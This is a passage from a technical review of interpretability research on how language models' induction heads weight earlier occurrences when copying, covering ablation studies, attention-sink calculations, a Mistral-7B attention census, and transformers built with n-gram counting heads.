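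A weaker recency bias remained. In Mistral, the correct target's probability was below 0.1 for the first episode and at least about 0.1 for the last. Qwen's and Gemma's peaks also grew towards the end of the prompt. The main pattern for these three models is an advantage for late episodes, although the published version's abstract describes retrieval as weakest in the middle.

### When the latest value is the right answer

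Random continuations have no correct order of preference, but a related kind of test has a correct answer. A key such as "visual art" receives one value after another, and the model has to name the current value. A head that matched on the key and copied the latest match would always be right, while counting would do worse with every update.

Wang and Sun introduced such a test in *Unable to Forget* (2025), with up to 46 keys and 400 values. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), Chattaraj and Raj asked 39 models for either the first or the latest value of each key. With three values per key, average accuracy was about 94% on both questions. With 300, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Every model did better on first values over the whole range of tests, though the difference was small for Claude Opus 4.5.

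When models got the latest value wrong, they gave an earlier value of the same key 56% of the time, and in most other cases they gave no value. With three values per key, these earlier values came mostly from the start of the sequence. As the number of updates grew, their average position moved towards the middle, which is also where it would be if the models were equally likely to choose any old value.

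*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found a preference for recent values instead. Of Qwen2.5-7B's 333 errors, 331 were old values of the correct variable, and the most recent old value came up more often than expected by chance. The results may differ because Guo and colleagues used prompts with a single changing variable among unrelated lines.

Guo and colleagues explain how old values can outweigh the current one even when none scores higher. In a simplified one-layer model that copies what it attends to, softmax divides the attention among the current value and all k old values.

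With k old values and equal scores, the current value gets 1/(k + 1) of the attention, as in counting. For 64 old values, that is 1.5%. To get as much attention as all 64 together, the current value needs a score higher than theirs by ln 64, or about 4.2. A head can therefore have a clear recency bias and still give most of its attention to outdated values.

These tests measure more than induction, because the prompt also specifies which value to return. In the simplest version, with 256 old values and brief reasoning, the newer models GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 prompts correctly, while GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of them.

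### Removing induction heads

Since Mamba and Falcon-Mamba also show peaks at the continuations, the peaks alone don't prove that induction heads cause them. Bajaj and colleagues therefore ranked the heads of each transformer by induction score and removed the top 1, 10, 50 or 100. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the top 100.

In 13 of the 16 combinations of model and number of heads removed, removing induction heads lowered the continuations' average probability more than removing random heads did. The exceptions were Qwen with one head removed and Gemma with one or ten removed.

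The absolute differences were small, with a median of 0.000035. The largest was 0.000226, for Llama with 100 heads removed, and there the continuations lost about a quarter of their probability. In Mistral, removing 100 induction heads lowered the average probability by about 0.00006, a few percent at most.

Removing 100 of Mistral's 1,024 heads leaves hundreds of others with similar induction scores, which may explain the small effect.

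In the five-episode experiment, removing induction heads often made models spread their predictions over several targets instead of favouring the correct one. This suggests the heads help select the longer match. Removing 50 or 100 random heads also sometimes disrupted the predictions.

Saanum and colleagues saw a much larger effect on their sequences of reordered tokens, which models can predict accurately from context. Removing all the induction heads reduced the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while removing the same number of other heads did little damage. The 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance.

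For the state-space and recurrent models, Bajaj and colleagues removed channels, which are individual entries in the models' internal vectors. They used a gradient-based estimate to pick the channels that contributed most to predicting the correct continuation. Removing the top 10% cut the continuations' probability by 90% to 97%, compared with 39% to 59% for random channels. Removing 1% gave inconsistent results. These models therefore seem to have components that serve a similar function to induction heads, though nobody has shown that they work the same way.

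### Removing random heads can strengthen induction

In their follow-up, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj and colleagues report exact probabilities for the test with a single repeated word. For the base models, the word's one continuation had these probabilities:

| Base model | Intact | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00103 | 0.00092 | 0.00934 |
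| Mistral-7B | 0.00060 | 0.00012 | 0.00085 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00169 | 0.00034 | 0.00274 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07125 | 0.00206 | 0.00478 |

Removing randomly chosen heads from outside the 300 with the highest induction scores raised the continuation's probability in three of the four models, including a ninefold increase in Llama. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some of these heads normally compete with induction or dilute it. The low probabilities in an intact model may therefore understate what its induction heads can do.

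This makes random removal an imperfect control. When removing random heads raises the probability and removing induction heads lowers it, the gap between the two results is larger than the damage from losing induction heads. Base Gemma has the opposite problem, because removing 100 heads of either kind destroyed most of the effect.

Gemma's decline was also abrupt. The continuation still had a probability of 0.053 with 20 induction heads removed, but only 0.002 with 30 removed. Testing only one number of removed heads could therefore suggest either that induction heads hardly matter or that they are essential, depending on the number chosen.

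Li, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, chose heads by their resemblance to a model of human memory. In that model, recalling one word makes people likely to recall words they studied close to it, especially those that came just after. The model fitted the attention of induction heads in 12 language models much better than a bell curve with the same number of parameters did.

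Removing the 10% of heads that fitted best usually harmed in-context learning on web text more than removing random heads. Li and colleagues caution that other heads may compensate for the removed ones, which may also matter for reasons unrelated to the memory-like pattern. They measured the pattern on a random sequence shown twice, so their results show how attention spreads around one match but not how heads choose among several.

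### Recalling a list after many similar lists

The follow-up also included a copying task that some models do well. Each prompt contained ten lists of 14 different letters, drawn from a set of 25. A copy followed each of the first nine lists, and the model had to copy the tenth. Only Llama and Qwen learned the task reliably.

After a correctly recalled letter, the instruction-tuned Llama went on to the next letter in the list with probability 0.98. Removing 50 induction heads lowered this to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. In the instruction-tuned Qwen, removing 50 induction heads lowered the probability from 0.97 to zero, while removing 50 random heads did not lower it. But removing 100 random heads also lowered it to zero.

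In this task, frequency and recency favor different continuations. A letter in the tenth list has occurred about ten times in the earlier lists and their copies, usually with other continuations. Each of those continuations typically occurred at least twice, once in a list and once in its copy, but the correct one may have occurred only once. Counting every match on the current letter would therefore give the correct continuation only about a tenth of the attention.

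Copying the latest match would always give the correct continuation, because the letter last occurred in the tenth list. Matching on two or three letters would usually give it too. The near-perfect recall is evidence against simple counting on this task, but it doesn't show whether the models relied on recency or longer matches.

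## How repeating a continuation changes its probability

In the tests by Bajaj and colleagues, one token had many continuations, each occurring once. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, instead studied a token that always has the same continuation and varied only the number of repetitions. They mainly used Meta's first LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters.

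Repeating the whole sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability that LLaMA-7B assigned to "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1.

### Two fixed tokens in random text

A repeated sentence gives a model many cues at once, so Yan and colleagues repeated only one or a few tokens. They generated 1,000 sentences of five to ten random tokens and chose which positions would stay fixed. They then repeated each sentence 20 times, drawing new random tokens for the other positions each time. If the sentences were only four tokens long and the pair A B stayed fixed, a prompt could begin "k A B t w A B h s A B f".

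When the two fixed tokens were adjacent, their probability rose from about 0 to about 0.4, much of it in the first several repetitions. When random tokens separated them, the probability rose to about 0.2, whatever the distance. Both effects were stronger in larger models, especially the effect for separated tokens. Yan and colleagues found similar curves in LLaMA-2, Mistral-7B and the older OPT and GPT-J families.

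These figures are averages over the two fixed tokens, A and B. The token before A is random, so A is harder to predict than B. If A's probability stayed near zero, an average of 0.4 would mean that B's probability reached about 0.8.

The result for separated tokens is weaker evidence that the model links them. Even a single fixed token became more probable with repetition, although a different random token came before it each time. In sentences of five to ten tokens, a fixed token makes up about 14% of the text on average, so a model that used only overall token frequencies would give it a probability of about 0.14, which isn't far below 0.2. Each sentence also kept the same length, so the fixed tokens came back at regular intervals, and a model could use that too.

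The link matters more for adjacent tokens. When Yan and colleagues prevented every token in LLaMA-65B from attending to the one before it, the effect shrank about tenfold. The same block would disable an induction circuit, which relies on a previous-token head, but it also removes everything else the model does with the previous token.

Yan and colleagues conclude that repetition strengthens the connection between any two tokens, but how well models copy also depends on which tokens are repeated. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) gave the Pythia family of language models a random token sequence and later repeated its beginning. The models could often supply the next token, but they did worse on sequences of rare tokens. A matching rule based only on whether two tokens are the same would not produce this difference.

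### Why the frequency predicts a flat line

If B has followed A all N times A has appeared before, counting gives B a probability of N/N, or 1, whether N is 1 or 20. Copying the latest match or the first match gives the same result. Under all three rules, B's probability jumps to 1 after the first observation and stays there, so a gradual rise means that something in the model responds to the number of observations.

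Imperfect matching doesn't explain the rise either, because every repetition adds non-matching positions along with the match, so their shares of the attention stay the same. With eight-token sentences and a match score of 3, B gets 74% of the attention however often the pattern repeats. (The calculation ignores the short random prefix at the start of each prompt.)

With smoothed counts, the probability of B rises as N grows because the pseudo-counts matter less, but add-one smoothing would make it rise far too slowly. LLaMA has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the probability would reach only 0.0007 after 20 repetitions. Reaching 0.4 by then would take a pseudo-count of about 0.001 per token.

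### How an attention sink produces a rise

An attention sink can make a head sensitive to the number of matches, just as the beginning-of-sequence token supplied pseudo-counts in the construction by D'Angelo and colleagues. If the sink weighs as much as four matches, and other positions get no attention, the share on B is

N / (N + 4)

That is 0.2 after one occurrence, 0.5 after four and 0.8 after sixteen.

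The shape of the curve also depends on the weighting rule. In the table below, the sink always weighs four times as much as the latest match. The recency bias is the same penalty used in earlier examples, 0.05 per token, and a repetition occurs every ten tokens.

| Earlier occurrences | Counting, no sink | Counting with a sink | Recency bias with a sink | Copying the latest match with a sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
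| 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

If a head copies only the latest match, attention to B stays flat even with a sink, because only one match gets any weight. With the recency bias, attention to B rises until the older matches have negligible weight and then levels off, whereas with equal weights it keeps rising towards 1. A rising curve is therefore evidence against a single head that copies only the latest match, but it doesn't require equal weights.

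These are shares of attention, which a language model has to turn into probabilities. Suppose the head multiplies its attention to B by 12 and adds the result to B's logit, the sink adds nothing to any logit, and all 32,000 tokens start with equal logits. B's probability is then 0.0003 after one occurrence, 0.01 after four, 0.32 after sixteen and 0.41 after twenty. One counting head with a sink could therefore produce a rise as large as the one Yan and colleagues observed. Their rise came earlier, and matching it would require a sink that takes less attention or help from other parts of the model. They did not test whether sinks were responsible.

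### Attention to a repeated word in newer models

In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) measured how attention to a word changes with the number of copies. Each prompt contained up to 30 copies of a noun, followed by a new sentence such as "The word I keep thinking about is". Total attention from the end of the prompt to the copies grew with their number in all three next-token models whose attention Wang examined.

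The formula N/(N + c) gives a rough comparison, where c is the weight of everything else relative to one copy. One can choose c to fit the attention with three copies and then predict the attention with thirty:

| Model | Measured, 3 copies | Measured, 30 copies | Predicted, 30 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

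Total attention to the repeated material grew with the number of copies, as it would if the copies competed with something of roughly fixed weight. It grew about as much as the formula predicts in OLMo and somewhat less in the Qwen models. The measurements cover only ten words, and they are not evidence about induction heads in particular, because the copies don't follow earlier occurrences of "is".

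More attention did not always mean a higher probability. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the noun's average probability at the end of the new sentence peaked at 0.125 with five copies and fell to 0.062 with thirty. This average peaked before thirty copies in 12 of the 13 models Wang tested. Some other part of these models must offset the extra attention.

Wang tested prompts that ended right after the copies in three models, including the two Qwen models in the table. The noun's probability did climb, levelling off at around 20 copies. In these prompts the current token is the noun itself, and only the same noun has ever followed it. Its frequency as a continuation is therefore 1 from the second copy on, so frequency alone can't explain this rise either.

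### Other explanations for the rise

Several heads could produce a rise together even if each copied from only one occurrence, because more heads may have something to copy as the text gets longer. For example, a head that favours matches about 100 tokens back has nothing to copy during the first few repetitions if the text is still too short. The heads that Saanum and Schulz found in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B differed in whether they favoured early or late copies, which makes this explanation plausible.

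Longer matches could explain the rise for whole sentences. Each time "Answer is A" repeats, more of the text before the current token matches the text before its most recent earlier occurrence. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that some heads give more weight to longer repeats. Longer matches can't explain the rise for a pair of tokens in random text, because the token before the pair almost never matches. But they may explain why Yan and colleagues got a stronger effect from a fixed three-token phrase than from a two-token one.

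A model might also recognise that a text is repetitive and rely more on copying. This would often improve its predictions, because each repetition makes the pattern more likely to continue. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that some neurons amplify the copying signal from induction heads. If these neurons amplified the signal more in repetitive text, B's probability would rise even if the heads' attention to B stayed constant.

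An experiment could separate this explanation from the attention sink by repeating an unrelated pair, C D, more often while keeping the number of A B pairs fixed. The extra C D pairs give A no new matches, so a sink wouldn't increase attention to B. B's probability would still rise if the model relied more on copying in repetitive text generally.

Models can learn to expect repetition from their training text. In 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, Yan and colleagues found that the more often a word had occurred in a 1,024-token window, the more likely it was to come next. The models' predictions rise in a similar way, but the Wikipedia result concerns single words rather than pairs. Very common words such as "the" also reach high counts most often, and they are likely to come next anyway, so they may account for part of the trend.

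They also trained small models to predict the last quarter of a text from the first three quarters. Hiding the earlier occurrences of words that reappeared in the last quarter raised the loss more than hiding the same number of random tokens. So repeated words help with prediction, but this result doesn't show how a model combines several occurrences.

### Repeated answers in a multiple-choice test

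Repetition also affects more realistic prompts. Yan and colleagues gave LLaMA-65B questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, after up to five worked examples. In one version, the answer to every example was D. They swapped the answer options so that the examples remained correct. The table shows the model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer was D:

| Number of examples | Balanced answers | All answers D |
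|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | 58.7% |
| 2 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| 3 | 59.3% | 71.4% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 75.7% |
| 5 | 59.5% | 77.2% |

Average accuracy on the other questions was 58.1% with five D examples and 64.4% with five balanced ones, so the model was choosing D more often in general. After a single D example, D is the only token that has followed "Answer:". Counting and copying the latest match would both already put all their weight on D, so neither explains the further increase.

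With five examples, accuracy on D questions was 61.6% when half the example answers were D and 66.9% when three quarters were. Either sensitivity to frequency or copying the latest answer could explain this increase, because the latest answer is D in about half the prompts in the first case and about three quarters in the second. Averages over many prompts therefore can't distinguish the two rules here.

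### Pretrained models on random Markov chains

Random Markov chains provide a better test because each token has several continuations with known probabilities. Liu, Boullé and colleagues (*LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, 2024) gave LLaMA-2-13B digit sequences from random four-state chains, without instructions. They considered only the logits for the four digits. The model's predictions approached the true transition probabilities as the sequences grew, and its loss curves resembled those of a program that counts bigrams.

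*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) found no clear difference between the errors of Gemma-2B and frequency counting on a three-state chain. In Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B, errors fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the sequence length, as they do when averaging more observations. Errors wouldn't fall this way if the models copied the latest match, and they would stop falling under a fixed recency penalty. The models must therefore combine many observations, though not necessarily in one head.

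Gemma-2B did better than strict counting on a 700-state chain. The states were successive values of a randomly moving quantity, so nearby states had similar continuations. Counting can't use that similarity because it treats every state separately.

Models don't always weight the number of observations correctly. *BayesBench* (2026) asked models to predict the next flip of a biased coin and compared their predictions with those of the add-one rule. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to one half, while larger models' predictions often moved too far towards 0 or 1.

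Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, looked for such statistics inside Qwen3-1.7B. They used hidden Markov models, in which each token is a noisy sign of an underlying state that follows a Markov chain. They ran the model on one sequence and changed its internal vectors to encode the bigram prediction for another sequence.

When there was little noise and the tokens behaved almost like an ordinary Markov chain, the model's output shifted towards the inserted prediction. With more noise and a slowly changing state, the same intervention had almost no effect, but inserting a prediction based on the last four tokens still worked. So the model seems to use bigram statistics where they are nearly sufficient. Dai and colleagues changed the vectors that carry the combined output of all earlier components, so their results don't show which heads, if any,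 do the counting.

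## Which earlier occurrence Mistral-7B copies from when it reads novels

Most of the language-model experiments so far used repeated phrases, random tokens or artificial sequences. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Mark Oskin measured Mistral-7B's attention on ordinary prose, as part of a project to extend its context window. A small group of heads copied from earlier occurrences of the current token, but neither counting nor copying the latest match describes which ones they copied from most.

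### A census of 1,024 heads

Oskin took 100 windows of 2,048 tokens from four novels and recorded where each of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads attended from 102,400 positions. Oskin categorized the attended tokens by their position relative to the current token.

About 60% of all attention went to sinks, which included the beginning-of-sequence token, the first 64 positions of the window, newlines, and any token that took more than 5% of a window's attention. The share was 84% in layer 2 and 35% to 39% in layers 0 and 13. Oskin tested two layers by spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens, and this harmed predictions more than switching the head off. Attending to a sink therefore lets a head contribute little.

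The remaining 40% was distributed as follows:

| Where the attention went | Share of non-sink attention |
|---|---|
| The current token and the 64 before it | 52.5% |
| Content words at least 65 tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation at least 65 tokens back | 17.3% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, matching quotation marks and similar | 5.8% |
| An earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5% |
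| The token after the last occurrence of the current token | 1.7% |
| The same, but matching on a middle-layer vector instead of the token | 1.7% |

Few heads specialised. For the median head, the largest single category held only 23% of its non-sink attention.

The 1.7% in the sixth row (0.7% of all attention) is the census's closest measure of induction. But this row counts only attention to the token after the *last* occurrence. If a head attended equally to the tokens after four earlier occurrences of "said", the row would include only a quarter of that attention. The rest would fall in the first three rows, depending on the distance and the kind of word. The row would include all of this attention if the head copied only from the latest match, and none if it copied only from the first. It therefore can't show which weighting rule is more common.

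The figure is also an average over all heads and positions, including positions where the current token has not appeared before. In a separate measurement that counted the continuations of all earlier occurrences, head 0 in layer 18 put 51% of its non-sink attention on them. Induction can therefore be the main activity of a particular head even if it is a small part of the model's attention overall.

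### Copying from the occurrence the heads attend to

The main test measures how well different copying rules reproduce Mistral's predictions. Oskin started with a fixed "lexical forecaster", a simple word-based predictor, and counted how often its top prediction matched Mistral's most probable token, whether or not that token was the next word in the novel. Each rule then picked one earlier occurrence of the current token and copied what followed it. A gain of one point means that adding the rule produced agreement with Mistral at one more position in a hundred.

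One rule used the occurrence that a set of 16 "reader heads" attended to. Oskin chose these heads on half of the novels and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. Thirteen heads made the list both times, all of them in layers 15 to 22 of the model's 32 layers. The other rules chose an occurrence without using the reader heads:

| Occurrence the rule copied from | Gain in the two tests, in points |
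|---|---|
| The one the 16 reader heads attended to | +1.56, +1.60 |
| The one chosen by each of four text-only methods | +0.83 to +0.96 |
| The latest | +0.59, +0.74 |
| The one chosen by summing the attention of all 1,024 heads | +0.77, +0.38 |
| A random one | +0.30, +0.49 |
| The one with the most frequent successor | +0.16, +0.62 |

Copying from the latest occurrence recovered 38% of the reader heads' gain in one test and 46% in the other. Copying from a random occurrence recovered half to two thirds as much, so recency was informative. But part of the gain from any of these rules must come from copying at all, regardless of which occurrence the rule picks.

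The four text-only methods did better than choosing the latest occurrence. One chose the occurrence preceded by the longest run of tokens matching the current ones. Another did the same with 256 classes of words, so that similar words could match. The third used a learned measure of similarity over the previous eight tokens, and the fourth broke ties by recency. All four scored within about 0.1 points of each other, so matching word classes or using a learned similarity helped little more than matching exact tokens.

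Adding the reader heads to the best text-only method raised agreement by a further 0.90 and 0.94 points. Agreement was also higher than with the reader heads alone, so the text-only method found some predictions that the heads missed.

Copying was the only use of distant attention that helped much in this test. Oskin searched all 1,024 heads for the 40 whose attention best predicted the model's next token, and all 40 did so by attending to the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Rules based on attention to the current token, the previous token or tokens 9 to 16 positions back gained at most 0.08 points. Such attention may still be very important to the model, since it can gather information that later layers use.

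The gains are small partly because the forecaster was already right at many of the same positions. In one test, the reader-head rule made a prediction at 20% of positions and was right at 47% of those, so it matched Mistral's top token at about 9% of all positions. In the other, it made a prediction at 10% of positions and was right at 62% of those, or about 6% of all positions. Yet agreement rose by only about 1.6 points.

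The rule fired at different rates, so attention may also have helped decide *when* to copy. Oskin set the rules' thresholds on the half of the novels not used for testing. If the reader heads' threshold depended on how strongly they attended to an occurrence, part of their advantage could come from avoiding bad copies rather than choosing better occurrences.

### The forecaster probably includes counts

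In the test in the last row of the table, choosing the most frequent successor did worse than choosing an occurrence at random. This looks like strong evidence against counting, but the result depends on what information the forecaster already had.

Oskin does not define the forecaster in the main text, but describes the reader heads' gain as going "beyond what a count of earlier occurrences already gives". This suggests that the forecaster includes such a count. In that case, it would often already predict the most frequent successor.

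Suppose A was followed by B three times and then by C, and the forecaster predicts B. Copying the most frequent successor also gives B, so it adds nothing to the score, even if Mistral predicts B too. Copying from the latest occurrence gives C, which adds to the score whenever Mistral predicts C. A rule therefore gains by matching Mistral where the forecaster doesn't, so a rule that repeats the forecaster's method can't gain much.

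This would also explain how a random occurrence could do better than the most frequent successor. The most frequent successor should generally match the model's prediction more often than a random occurrence's successor does, so a random choice can do better only at adding information the forecaster doesn't already have. The small gains of +0.16 and +0.62 therefore don't show that copying the latest match describes Mistral better than counting does. A fair comparison would measure each rule on its own, or add each to a forecaster that uses neither.

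The reader-head rule is also limited as evidence about weighting because it picks the occurrence with the most attention and ignores how the heads divide the rest. For the same four continuations, a head could give the three Bs weights of 0.22, 0.23 and 0.25, and C a weight of 0.30. The rule would copy C, but the head's output would favour B by 0.70 to 0.30. A head that came close to counting could therefore appear to select one occurrence. The test shows that the heads' attention contains useful information about which occurrence to use, but it doesn't show whether their output combines several.

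### Occurrences with no matching phrase before them

The reader heads favoured the same occurrence as the longest-match rule 44% of the time in one test and 51% in the other. In about a tenth of the cases where the reader-head rule fired, it agreed with Mistral and the longest-match rule did not. Oskin examined these 7,145 cases more closely:

| Property of the occurrence the heads favoured | First test | Second test |
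|---|---|---|
| Shared no token before the current one | 78% | 80% |
| Shared at most one such token | 91% | 92% |
| Was the latest occurrence | 40% | 35% |
| Median distance | 72 tokens | 127 tokens |

In one example, the current text ended in "to pay the" and the heads favoured an earlier "to tell the" from the same scene, which had continued with "coach". In another, the text ended in "said the" and the heads favoured a "the" hundreds of tokens earlier that was followed by "sergeant". In both examples the current token, "the", had to match, but the word before it was different.

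Oskin concludes that the heads choose which earlier occurrence to copy from by its content, such as the scene or the person under discussion. This would make them similar to the adaptive heads in Qwen2.5. It would also explain why the text-only methods did worse, since none of them could recognise a scene from the last few words.

The 78% and 80% are weak evidence for this on their own. Oskin selected cases in which the heads disagreed with a rule that always takes the longest match, so the occurrences they favoured would tend to have short matches. Most earlier occurrences of a word like "the" probably follow a different word, and Oskin did not measure how many of the alternatives did. The heads also improved agreement with Mistral by 0.90 and 0.94 points beyond the best text-only method, which is better evidence because choosing arbitrarily among poorly matching occurrences would be unlikely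 to do that.

Recency probably played a part too. The heads copied from the latest occurrence 35% to 40% of the time, whereas a random choice among 20 occurrences would pick the latest only 5% of the time. But they often copied from much further back, and in a tenth of the cases in the first test the occurrence was at least 695 tokens away. With a penalty of 0.05 per token, an occurrence 695 tokens away would score about 31 points lower than one at the median distance of 72 tokens. The heads' actual penalty must therefore be much smaller, or differences in content must be able to outweigh a very large one.

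Alternatively, the heads may not determine the prediction. The layers before layer 15 may already have made "coach" a likely next word, and a head could then attend to the earlier "coach" because it matches that prediction. The head would agree with Mistral's final prediction without having caused it, and it would outperform any text-only method because those methods have no access to the model's internal vectors. Removing the reader heads and measuring whether "coach" became less likely would distinguish the two explanations, but Oskin did not remove any heads.

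### Attention grows with the length of the match

The same novels show how attention depends on the length of the match. Oskin compared the attention on each continuation with the head's average attention at the same distance. A "lift" of 1 means no preference. The table shows lifts for continuations whose preceding tokens match one, two, or at least three of the most recent tokens, including the current one:

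| Head | One token | Two tokens | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 heads, weighted by their attention | 1.7 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Layer 18, head 0 | 20.7 | 176.3 | 147.0 |
| Layer 18, head 2 | 15.9 | 79.7 | 86.1 |
| Layer 20, head 6 | 7.0 | 52.3 | 66.7 |
| Layer 19, head 17 | 4.8 | 11.7 | 12.0 |
| Layer 22, head 29 | 3.2 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

The preference for longer matches was widespread. Of the 107 heads with a lift of at least 3 for one-token matches, 101 had a lift at least 1.5 times as high for longer matches.

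Oskin compares this with the soft matching of D'Angelo and colleagues, in which attention grows exponentially with the overlap between contexts. The step from one matching token to two fits that description. In head 0 of layer 18, the second token multiplied the lift by 8.5, which would correspond to about 2.1 points of score in a softmax. A third token added nothing in that head and little in most of the others. Soft matching allows for this because it can score each position in the context differently, but the data don't show exponential growth beyond two tokens.

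The lifts also overstate the effect of match length if longer matches tend to share attention with fewer other matches. Suppose a head matches on the current token alone and weights all matches equally. If the current token is "the", which has occurred 60 times before, three of them after the same word as now, each match gets 1/60 of the attention. If the current token is instead the second piece of a name that has occurred three times, always after the same first piece, each match gets 1/3.

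Continuations after a match of at least two tokens get 0.175 of the attention on average, about ten times the 0.017 that continuations after a one-token match get, even though the head ignores every token except the current one. The difference remains among tokens at the same distance. Isolating the effect of match length would require comparing long and short matches that compete for attention from the same position.

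The five-episode test by Bajaj and colleagues showed that a longer match can determine what the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B predicts. The census suggests that Mistral-7B has a similar preference for longer matches in ordinary prose, though the exact strength of that preference is uncertain.

### Not every reader head is an induction head

Oskin also measured attention to the earlier occurrence itself, rather than the token after it. Of the 13 reader heads chosen in both tests, nine attended more to the token after the earlier occurrence and four attended more to the occurrence itself. One of the four, head 21 in layer 15, put 29% of its non-sink attention on earlier occurrences of the current token and 3% on the tokens after them.

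The four heads in the second group can't copy the continuation directly. In a model like Mistral, the vector at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones, so the vector at an earlier "the" can't record that "coach" came next. These heads may instead help a later head find the right place, as in a circuit that Olsson and colleagues saw evidence for in GPT-2.

The reader-head rule doesn't distinguish between the two groups because it uses the attended occurrence to find a continuation in the text, whether or not the head itself read that continuation. If the rule predicts well, the head's attention identifies a useful occurrence, but the head doesn't necessarily copy from it.

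### Token heads and concept heads

A model can also copy by meaning without first matching the current token. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy the next token exactly, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word or name. The study covered OLMo-2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama models, but not Mistral.

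To find both kinds of head, they wrote a random sequence of tokens, then a name or phrase of several tokens, then the random sequence again. They recorded each head's output at the end of the repeat and inserted it into a prompt whose first half was different. A head received a high concept score if this raised the probability of the name's *second* token, because it had apparently copied more than the next token. For the token score, they replaced the name with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token.

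If the next word was "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads attended to "window" and concept heads attended to "ane". Information about the whole word is available only at its last token.

Feucht and colleagues then removed the top-scoring heads of each kind. In Llama-2-7B, removing concept heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at exact copying. Removing token heads made it fail to copy random tokens, though it could still translate. With 32 token heads removed, it paraphrased a sentence it should have copied, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". The separation was less clear in Pythia.

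Oskin regards the Mistral results as consistent with these two routes and describes the token route as counting what followed the current token. But the experiments of Feucht and colleagues don't show that token heads count, because each sequence in their scoring test had only one earlier copy. Oskin's evidence doesn't show it either, because the latest occurrence also recovered part of the reader heads' gain.

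It is also unclear whether Mistral's reader heads are closer to token heads or concept heads. Like token heads, they require an exact match to the current token and copy the exact token that followed it. But their choice among earlier occurrences seems to depend on meaning. A concept head could also qualify as a reader head when the next word is a single token, because the word's first token is then also its last. If the word had several tokens, a concept head would attend to a later position, which would not be counted as induction in the census.

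The reader-head test covers only earlier occurrences of the current token, so it can't detect copying that relies on meaning alone. A separate experiment suggests that such copying works in Mistral over short distances. Oskin hid a seven-digit code in a text among three similar items, then asked for it by describing the associated object without using any of the same content words. Mistral found the code 95% of the time when it was about 1,000 tokens back, but only 6 times out of 81 in texts of about 32,000 tokens. When the question used the object's name, Mistral found the code 72 times out of 81 in the longer texts. Most retrieval over long distances therefore seems to require a shared word, even if meaning helps to choose among several places where the word occurs.

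Two other studies build on the heads that Feucht and colleagues identified. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) examined the top induction heads of Llama-2-7B on sentences that mention an item twice. The heads attended strongly to the second mention in the test sentences but not in a control, so context affected which mention they used. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models reuse the pronoun that a text has linked to a person's occupation. Removing a small set of concept heads caused large drops in accuracy, which is direct evidence that a model can depend on heads that retrieve by meaning.

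## Language models built to count or to copy the latest match

Mistral-7B's heads learned their weighting rules during training, so identifying those rules takes careful measurement. Other researchers have built a weighting rule, or at least a strong preference for one, into the model. They know the rule in advance and can measure how well the model predicts text.

### Heads that count by design

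Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024, *In-Context Language Learning*) found counting heads in trained transformers before building such heads themselves. They trained the transformers on strings from random automata, which had 4 to 12 states and emitted a symbol each time they changed state. Each training sequence contained 10 to 20 strings from one automaton. As with random Markov chains, the model had to learn the statistics of each sequence from the sequence itself.

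In a transformer with eight layers and one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the previous token. Together they gave each position a record of the two tokens before it. The head in layer 5 then attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current pair of tokens. It didn't favor occurrences where the automaton had been in its current state, as it might have if the model had inferred the automaton.

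Akyürek and colleagues also trained small networks, called probes, to read statistics from the models' internal vectors. The probes recovered the frequencies of continuations after one or two tokens more accurately from transformers than from recurrent or convolutional models. Transformers had no clear advantage for raw counts. One would expect this from heads that average, since their output contains proportions without totals.

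The researchers then built n-gram heads, which count by construction. Each gives equal weight to every position that followed an earlier occurrence of the last one, two or three tokens, and none to the rest. These weights are fixed, so training only changes how the model uses the resulting average of the vectors at those positions.

They trained language models with 340 million parameters on 7 billion tokens of text. In each model, they replaced the second layer and the second-to-last layer with n-gram heads that matched on one, two and three tokens, keeping the number of parameters about the same. Besides a transformer, they tested RetNet and GLA, which compress earlier text into a state of fixed size:

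| Model | Perplexity without n-gram heads | Perplexity with them | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16.96 | 15.82 | 6.7% |
| RetNet | 16.55 | 15.86 | 4.2% |
| GLA | 15.65 | 15.24 | 2.6% |
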